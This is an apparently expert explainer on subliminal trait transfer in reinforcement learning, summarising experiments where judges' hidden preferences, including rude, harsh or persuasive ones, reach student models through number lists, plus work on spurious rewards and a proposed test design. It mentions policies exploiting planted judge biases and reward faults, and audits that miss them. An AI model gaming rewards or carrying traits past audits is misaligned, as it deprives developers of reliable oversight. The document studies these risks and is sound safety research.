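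Even judges with the same preference and the same fine-tuning data can push students in opposite directions. For Llama students writing numbers, the researchers trained eight versions of each fine-tuned judge that differed only in random seed. With one version of the elephant and tiger judges, $S$ was +0.092, and with another it was −0.093. Averaged over all versions and animals, there was no transfer. Absorption, the alignment between the judges' score difference and the student's preference, explained part of the variation, with a correlation of 0.65 with $S$ across the 48 combinations of animal pair and judge version.

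Absorption was less useful for predicting which of the 46 main conditions would succeed. A rule based on it was right for 57% of them, while predicting failure every time would have been right for 61%. The condition with the highest absorption, 0.42, had an $S$ of only 0.007. In another, transfer occurred even though the judges showed no detectable emission before training and absorption was negative. Kim and Choi attribute such cases to changes during training, such as students starting to write lists on which the judges' traits showed more strongly. They have some measurements to support this explanation, but they developed it from the same conditions it explains.

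### Judges built on other models

The policy and the judge started as the same model in all of these conditions. Kim and Choi also trained the Llama students with judges built on Qwen3 1.7B and the Qwen students with judges built on Llama 3.2 1B, and found no established transfer in any of the 46 conditions. They then repeated eight conditions in which the original judges had succeeded, this time with judges built on 8-billion-parameter models from both families. None of the 16 combinations produced established transfer, although in half the judge was built on a larger model from the student's own family.

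The contrast between 18 successes and none is partly due to sample size. The runs with other judges had eight pairs per condition, while every success in the main experiment had at least 16. With only their first eight pairs, none of the original 46 conditions would have met the standard for established transfer either, though several would have come very close.

Averages give a fairer comparison. Across the 46 conditions, the precision-weighted average of $S$ was 0.016 with the student's own model as judge and 0.002 with the other small model. The second figure has a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.005, so any average effect with that judge probably changes the ratio of the two names by no more than about 1%. When the two judges were compared directly on the same pairs, $S$ averaged 0.010 higher with the student's own model (interval 0.006 to 0.014). The difference was similar when the researchers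 weighted all conditions equally, but its interval just included zero. In the eight conditions with larger judges, the average fell from 0.041 with the original judges to −0.007 with larger judges from the student's family and 0.012 with those from the other family. Part of this drop is to be expected, because the researchers had picked conditions in which the original judges had done well.

The other judges failed even though their scores carried their traits. This emission was present in 45 of the 46 conditions with the other small model, and the students moved about as far from their starting point as before, or further in many conditions. But the traits affected the scores of different lists. The difference between an elephant judge's and a tiger judge's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the same difference for judges built on the student's own model.

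Each judge tended to favour lists that, if reinforced, would have moved its own model towards its animal. For judges built on the other small model, the correlation between the score difference and that model's response was 0.17, the same as for the student's own judge and the student. But the two models' responses to the same lists had a correlation of only 0.04. Even a larger model from the same family had a correlation of only 0.12 with the student, so a shared name and developer are evidently not enough to make two models respond alike.

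The spelling of animal names is an exception, because all the judges favoured invented words containing letters from their own animal's name. In the ten conditions where Qwen students wrote words for Llama judges, absorption correlated with $S$ at 0.84. The researchers estimate that this shared pattern would produce an average $S$ of only 0.003 to 0.005, which is too small to establish in any single condition.

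Ordinary prose has many more patterns that different models share, so a judge built on another model might pass on more through it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, another LessWrong post, describes an experiment that trained models to imitate another model's prose. Gemma 3 12B answered open-ended questions with a hidden positive sentiment towards a subject such as New York City or Ronald Reagan, and aggressive filters removed text that mentioned the subject, even implicitly. Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and Gemma 3 4B all acquired the preference from the remaining answers. They learned from text rather than scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that a judge from another family protects a policy when the answers are sentences.

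### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi also tested traits that would give a developer more reason to worry. They told some judges that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the judges paired with them that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only words or numbers, and the rules excluded both of the paired judges' adjectives. After training, the researchers measured how the students described their own manner, for example by the probability they gave each adjective after "I am". The experiment had twelve conditions, each with 40 pairs of students.

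The table gives the effect size after 80 updates. The effect size is the average $S$ divided by its standard deviation across pairs. The six conditions with established transfer are in bold.

| Student and text | Rude | Harsh | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | **+0.51** |
| Qwen, words | +0.20 | **+0.95** | **+0.42** |
| Qwen, numbers | **−0.57** | **+0.62** | **−0.41** |

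In four of the six, the students moved towards their judges' traits, and in the other two they moved away. An effect size of 0.95 means that the shift was consistent across pairs, not that the students became very harsh.

The researchers checked whether the shifts would change the student's choices on 80 items that asked it to pick which of two adjectives described it better. They compared the probabilities of the two adjectives and counted the more probable one as the student's implied choice. These choices shifted in the judge's direction in three conditions, all with Qwen students, but by at most one percentage point, which is less than one item in 80. In two other conditions, they shifted in the opposite direction at some point during training.

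The measures also disagreed: Qwen students writing numbers for the rude and polite judges moved against their judges on the main preference margin but with them on the forced-choice items. It is unclear which of these counts as inheriting rudeness, and both measure how a model describes itself. The researchers do not report whether the students' replies to ordinary questions became ruder. The judges' prompts also named different adjectives, so naming the word could explain the effect, as it may have with the animals. Testing a judge told that it hates being rude would help to separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of the judge's attitude towards it.

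These conditions are a better test of the researchers' predictions, because the researchers had already chosen their measures using the animals. The three conditions with the weakest absorption, all with Llama students, showed no transfer at any point. The other nine began to move in the direction that absorption had predicted. Later transfer was much harder to predict. Absorption correlated with transfer at 0.32 to 0.46 between updates 8 and 32, but at only 0.14 by update 80. Kim and Choi propose checking a judge for a list of named traits before training. These results suggest that such a check could identify some risks early, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a judge safe for a long training run.

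### How close this comes to a reward model

The paper describes its setting as standard GRPO with a language model as the judge, and extends its warning to "the most common form of reinforcement learning on language models". The policy's updates are standard, but the score is unusual because it is a log-probability rather than a written grade or a trained reward model's output. Developers use related scores in on-policy distillation and in some methods for training reasoning, but they don't usually use them to reward a chatbot for good answers.

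This kind of score probably made transfer easier. The part of the score that the two judges share correlates almost perfectly with the student's own log-probability for the same list (0.98 for fine-tuned judges and 1.00 for prompted ones). The students were therefore mainly learning to write lists to which they already gave high probability, and the rest of the score reflected how a prompt or fine-tuning had changed the same network. The earlier argument for expecting positive absorption relies on this connection, which a reward model with its own output layer lacks.

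A judge that graded number lists from 1 to 10 might also give most of them the same grade, and tied lists carry no information about the trait. But a trained reward model returns a number with many decimals, so it can order lists that a person would consider equally good. Order alone was enough to pass on the trait in the two conditions tested. The experiment does not show whether the reward model's order would reflect a trait of that model, or whether it would move a policy in the corresponding direction.

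The models are also far smaller than the ones most people use, and the result comes from one group's recent preprint. Kim and Choi have published their code and the results for every pair, so others can check the statistics without training any models.

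## What a decisive test would need

A policy can share a preference with its reward model without having learned it from the scores. Both may have got it from the same starting model, or training may have strengthened a habit the policy already had, as almost any reward would have. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* dealt with both possibilities by comparing policies whose judges differed in their favourite animal, but those judges scored text by its log-probability. No published experiment seems to have made the same comparison with trained reward models.

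### Preferences from the starting model

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied how models weigh honesty against kindness. They told each model that someone had tasted a friend's cake and gave the person's true opinion in stars. They then asked which of eight phrases (such as "not amazing") the person would say. They used the answers to estimate how much weight a model puts on being informative, on being kind, and on how the speaker comes across.

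They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using both DPO and PPO, and repeated the test throughout training. Policies built on Qwen put more weight on being informative than policies built on Llama, with both datasets and both algorithms. The dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions produced more informative policies than the one that stresses harmlessness, but neither dataset made the Qwen and Llama policies converge.

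A Qwen policy could therefore share this preference with a Qwen-based reward model from the start. The study can't show how much a reward model contributes, because every PPO run used the same one. One measure suggests the contribution could be large. On a scale of how much the speaker wants to seem informative rather than kind, PPO brought all four policies to about 0.7, while under DPO the Qwen policies went almost to 1 and the Llama policies stayed lower. The shared reward model or PPO itself may have caused this convergence. Training was also short, with one pass through the data.

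A shared starting model doesn't guarantee a shared trait, either. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares which opinions and factual claims models give up under pressure, including models that developers released from the same base after different training. The base was the worst predictor of which claims a finished model would give up, and the model's own checkpoint after DPO was the best. The base was a better predictor for five OLMo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning alone, accounting for 33 to 94% of the pattern. A common origin is therefore a more plausible explanation for a shared trait when little other training comes between the starting model and reinforcement learning.

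### Habits that training strengthens under any reward

Training can change a policy a great deal even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards assigned at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

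*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows often. Suppose the rule blocks further pushes in a direction once a token's probability has moved that way by 20% of its old value. A token that starts at 85% can't reach its upper limit of 102%, so the rule never blocks upward pushes, but it does block downward pushes once the token falls below 68%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the token's probability rises on average. A token that starts at 2% can reach both of its limits, 2.4% and 1.6%, so the rule can block pushes in either direction.

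One such habit in this Qwen model was reasoning in computer code. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from about 65% to over 90%, and answers with code tended to be right more often.

Later work disputes the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards left its performance roughly unchanged or produced small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are.

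In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty rewards and consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition, and that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that one starting model changed more than another when both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards.

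The problem matters here even if none of these explanations is right. If a policy already tends to favour elephants, training might strengthen that tendency whatever the reward model prefers. Something similar happened in one set of eight pairs in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, where Llama students writing numbers moved towards elephants under both an elephant-loving judge and a tiger-loving one. With the elephant-loving judge, their margin for naming the elephant over the tiger rose by 0.79, which more than doubled the odds. With the tiger-loving judge, it rose by 0.88. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like strong evidence of inheritance.

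Measuring students only before and after training can also make a judge's effect appear reversed. Llama students writing numbers for a sloth-loving judge became less likely to name the sloth, with a change of −0.59. The change was −0.77 for Llama students with a lemur-loving judge, so the sloth-loving judge still had an effect in the expected direction.

### Swapping the starting models

Researchers could separate the policy's own preferences from the reward model's by using two starting models and training all four combinations of reward model and policy. Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B would suit this because Christian and colleagues have shown that reward models built on them differ over agency and communion after identical training. Researchers would train both reward models on the same preference data, then use each to train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy on the same prompts.

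The table gives invented results for the log-odds of answering "freedom" rather than "love" after training.

| | Llama-based reward model | Gemma-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based policy | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Gemma-based policy | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A researcher who trained only the matching combinations would get results of +1.0 and −0.8, and might attribute the whole difference of 1.8 to the reward models. The other two combinations show that swapping the reward model changes the result by 0.2, while swapping the policy's starting model changes it by 1.6.

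Even this design would not show that the reward model's preference for freedom caused the 0.2. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in many other ways, including how they score length, and any of these differences could affect the policy. To test whether that preference is the cause, researchers need reward models that differ only in one known preference.

### Planting a preference

Researchers could add a few hundred comparisons to the ordinary preference data, each naming both an elephant and a tiger. In one version the answer favouring elephants would always win, in another the answer favouring tigers would always win, and in a third the winners would be random. The reward models trained on the three versions would all read the same words, so the mere mention of an elephant couldn't explain any differences between them. This matters because prompts that named an animal sometimes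 had the same effect whether they told the judge to love it or hate it.

All three would be Bradley-Terry reward models, each with its own scoring layer. Researchers would train them from both starting models with several random seeds. Multiple seeds are essential because judges that differed only in seed have pushed students in opposite directions.

The planted preference might be too weak to show in unrelated text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, judges trained on comparisons of this balanced kind showed their preference less strongly in their scores. Researchers should measure emission on the starting policies' answers before training any policy. If emission is near zero for number lists, a failure to transfer would be little evidence about what happens when the scores do carry the trait. Adding a cruder version that names only one animal would help show whether the experiment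 can detect transfer at all.

The policies should train on both number lists and ordinary requests. Number lists can't mention the animals, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a chatbot. Some ordinary answers will mention animals. To measure how much those mentions contribute, researchers could replace the scores of only those answers with scores from the reward model trained on random labels.

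### Correcting the scores in two ways

The reward model with a planted preference for elephants gives a score $r_E$, and its counterpart with random labels gives a score $r_0$. The counterpart may have other biases, but it has no planted preference for either animal. The difference between the scores is $b = r_E - r_0$.

One correction is the usual kind, estimated from an audit set before training. Researchers would predict $b$ from features such as an answer's length and whether it mentions an elephant, then subtract the prediction $\hat b$:

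$$r_{\text{audit}} = r_E - \hat b$$

If the policy still moves towards elephants relative to a policy trained with the corrected tiger model, the audit missed something that affected training. The researchers could then look for it by calculating $b - \hat b$ on the policy's later answers.

The other correction uses both reward models to score every answer that the policy writes during training:

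$$r_{\text{matched}} = r_E - b = r_0$$

The policy now trains on the counterpart's scores, but the elephant model still does its other jobs in the training code, such as choosing prompts or deciding when to stop. If the policy moves towards elephants anyway, the preference has reached it by some route other than the scores.

This part of the test needs few runs. By the screening-off argument, a policy trained on the matched scores should end up identical to one trained with the counterpart alone if both runs use the same random seed and exactly reproducible arithmetic. The paired students in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* sampled their answers independently, so the runs with identical rewards could not provide this exact check.

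Researchers would also need a random-reward arm. They could shuffle the eight scores in each group before calculating the advantages, which would keep the same set of advantages but remove any connection between them and the answers. If a preference grows just as much with shuffled scores, the reward model isn't needed to explain it. The number of updates per batch must match the main runs, because the effect of clipping depends on it.

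Shuffling also removes the reward for good answers and correct formats, so the policy will usually change much less than it does in normal training. Shuffling therefore can't replace the elephant-tiger comparison, in which the policy learns to write acceptable answers under both reward models. Gupta and Joshi recommend including random-reward and format-reward baselines and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it's hard to know how many of the findings are specific to Qwen.

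### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four hypotheses. A "gap" means the policy trained with the elephant model favours elephants more than the policy trained with the tiger model does.

| Hypothesis | Ordinary text, raw scores | Number lists, raw scores | Scores corrected from an audit | Scores matched on every answer | Shuffled scores or a swapped starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
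| No inheritance without a score difference | Gap only if the scores differ | Gap only if the scores differ | Gap only if a difference remains | No gap | No specific prediction |
| Audit blind spot | Gap | No specific prediction | Gap remains and may grow during training | No gap | No gap with shuffled scores |
| Transfer through unrelated text | No specific prediction | Gap | Gap unless the correction captures the pattern in the lists | No gap | No gap with shuffled scores; probably a smaller gap if the reward model and policy have different starting models |
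| Shared starting model | No gap | No gap | No gap | No gap | The policy's preference follows its own starting model, even with shuffled scores |

Several of these hypotheses could be true at once. The elephant model's scores for number lists might differ in a way the audit missed, and the policy might learn from that difference while also keeping preferences from its own starting model. The design can measure each contribution.

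If a gap on number lists appeared only when the policy and reward model were built on the same model, it would extend the results with judges to ordinary reward models. If the gap were equally large when they were built on different models, reward models would share patterns that judges' scores for number lists apparently do not. If there were no gap in either case, the result would be ambiguous until researchers checked how strongly the planted preference showed in the scores.

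The audit correction seems most likely to fail on ordinary text, where the policy can find many kinds of answer that were missing from the audit set. Number lists allow fewer kinds of answer, but a correction based on the wrong features could fail there too.

### Measuring a small change in preference

Measuring the probability a policy assigns to an animal's name can detect much smaller changes than sampling its answers can. Suppose two policies differ by 0.07 in their log-odds of choosing the elephant over the tiger, the average difference between paired students in the successful conditions of *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. If both policies choose each animal about half the time, their rates of choosing the elephant differ by only 1.75 percentage points. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 12,800 sampled answers from each policy, even before allowing for variation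 between training runs.

Researchers should collect sampled answers anyway, since a change in probabilities may never affect what users read. They should ask every forced-choice question with the animals in both orders, because reversing the order often reversed the direction of the result in that study. Another of its measures, the probability of the name at the start of a reply, was noisy. In three conditions where the preference margin moved, this probability varied 3.7 to 8.9 times as much between pairs of runs as the margin did. Detecting an effect of the same size with it would take about 14 to 79 times as many pairs.

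Researchers also need to decide in advance at which update to take the main measurement, because choosing afterwards could let them pick which result to report. At update 32, Qwen students writing words for rude and polite judges had moved detectably towards their judges' traits on the preference margin and on two measures of their answers. By update 80, the change in the margin was no longer statistically significant.

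### How many runs it would take

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between pairs. Let $d$ be the average difference divided by its standard deviation across pairs, and let $n$ be the number of independent pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest detectable effect is approximately

$$d \approx \frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

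The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed for an 80% chance of passing it. Forty pairs are enough to detect an effect as small as 0.44. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes $(2.8/0.2)^2$, or 196 pairs. With eight pairs, the effect would have to be about 1, and the approximation somewhat understates the effect needed with so few pairs.

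If the starting models are crossed and the planted preference has a similar effect in all four combinations, the required 196 pairs can be split among them, with 49 in each. With two runs per pair, two kinds of text and two versions of the scores (raw and corrected from an audit), this comes to 1,568 training runs. That is large but reasonable for small models. The tests of rude, harsh and persuasive judges in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* took 960 runs.

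Testing whether a shared starting model strengthens transfer is harder because it requires comparing one half of the pairs with the other. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between the halves takes about 784 pairs for each kind of text and version of the scores.

These figures assume that all pairs are independent, but they aren't if many policies are trained with the same reward models. Suppose eight pairs of policies share each pair of reward models, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The required number of policy pairs then rises by a factor of $1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$, from 196 to about 608. Training more reward models would be a better use of compute than training more policies with the same reward models and new seeds.

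Researchers need an equivalence test to show that a preference failed to transfer, because a result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. They first decide how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction. In the usual version, the 90% confidence interval must lie within the chosen limits. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing takes about $8.6/\Delta^2$ pairs, where $\Delta$ is the limit in standard deviations. A limit of 0.2 takes about 214 pairs, slightly more than are needed to detect an effect of that size.

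The limit should reflect something people care about. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, $S$ typically varied by about 0.03 between pairs. A standardised effect of 0.2 would therefore be an $S$ of 0.006, which changes the two policies' choices by at most 0.3 percentage points. Ruling out a difference of one percentage point would take only about 20 pairs with the same variation. But that result would apply only to one short training run, and a longer run or several rounds of training could produce a larger change.

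### What a developer could check before training

A developer who can't run this experiment can still examine how the reward model scores the policy's answers before training. For a visible bias, such as one toward flattery, the developer would sample several answers to each prompt and record how often flattering answers appear and their average advantage. If flattering answers make up 2% of the sample and have an average advantage of 1.5, the product is 0.03. A weaker bias with an average advantage of 0.2 on 30% of answers gives 0.06, so it may have the larger effect early in training.

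Gupta and Joshi describe evidence for this kind of estimate, drawn from arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. The drop in accuracy tracked the rewarded feature's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage. When any answer containing the word "python" earned the reward, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Policies did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

Testing for a hidden preference takes more work, because the developer can't tell which answers express it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* suggests measuring emission and absorption for a list of named traits, each paired with its opposite. The developer would have to train an ordinary reward model further to create a version with each trait, and those versions might not reveal a preference the original already has.

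The check can fail even for a trait on the list, because absorption changes during training. In one condition, the alignment between the judges' score differences and the students' preferences reversed in all four pairs that the researchers recorded, yet the trait still transferred. Across 102 recorded pairs, the alignment late in training had the same sign as the final change in preference in 51, the number expected by chance. Acting on the check may not help much either. When the researchers replaced a judge's prompt with the wording that had the strongest or weakest alignment, the strongest produced more transfer than the weakest in only 3 of 12 animal pairs.

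A short trial run can also miss biases. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 updates and never exploited the other two, so a trial of 50 updates would have found none. Judges can also become less reliable as the answers change. One judge without access to the correct solutions recognised 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, although that comparison did not involve reinforcement learning.

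Developers could catch more of these changes by repeating the checks on fresh answers every few dozen updates, and by saving earlier versions of the policy to return to.
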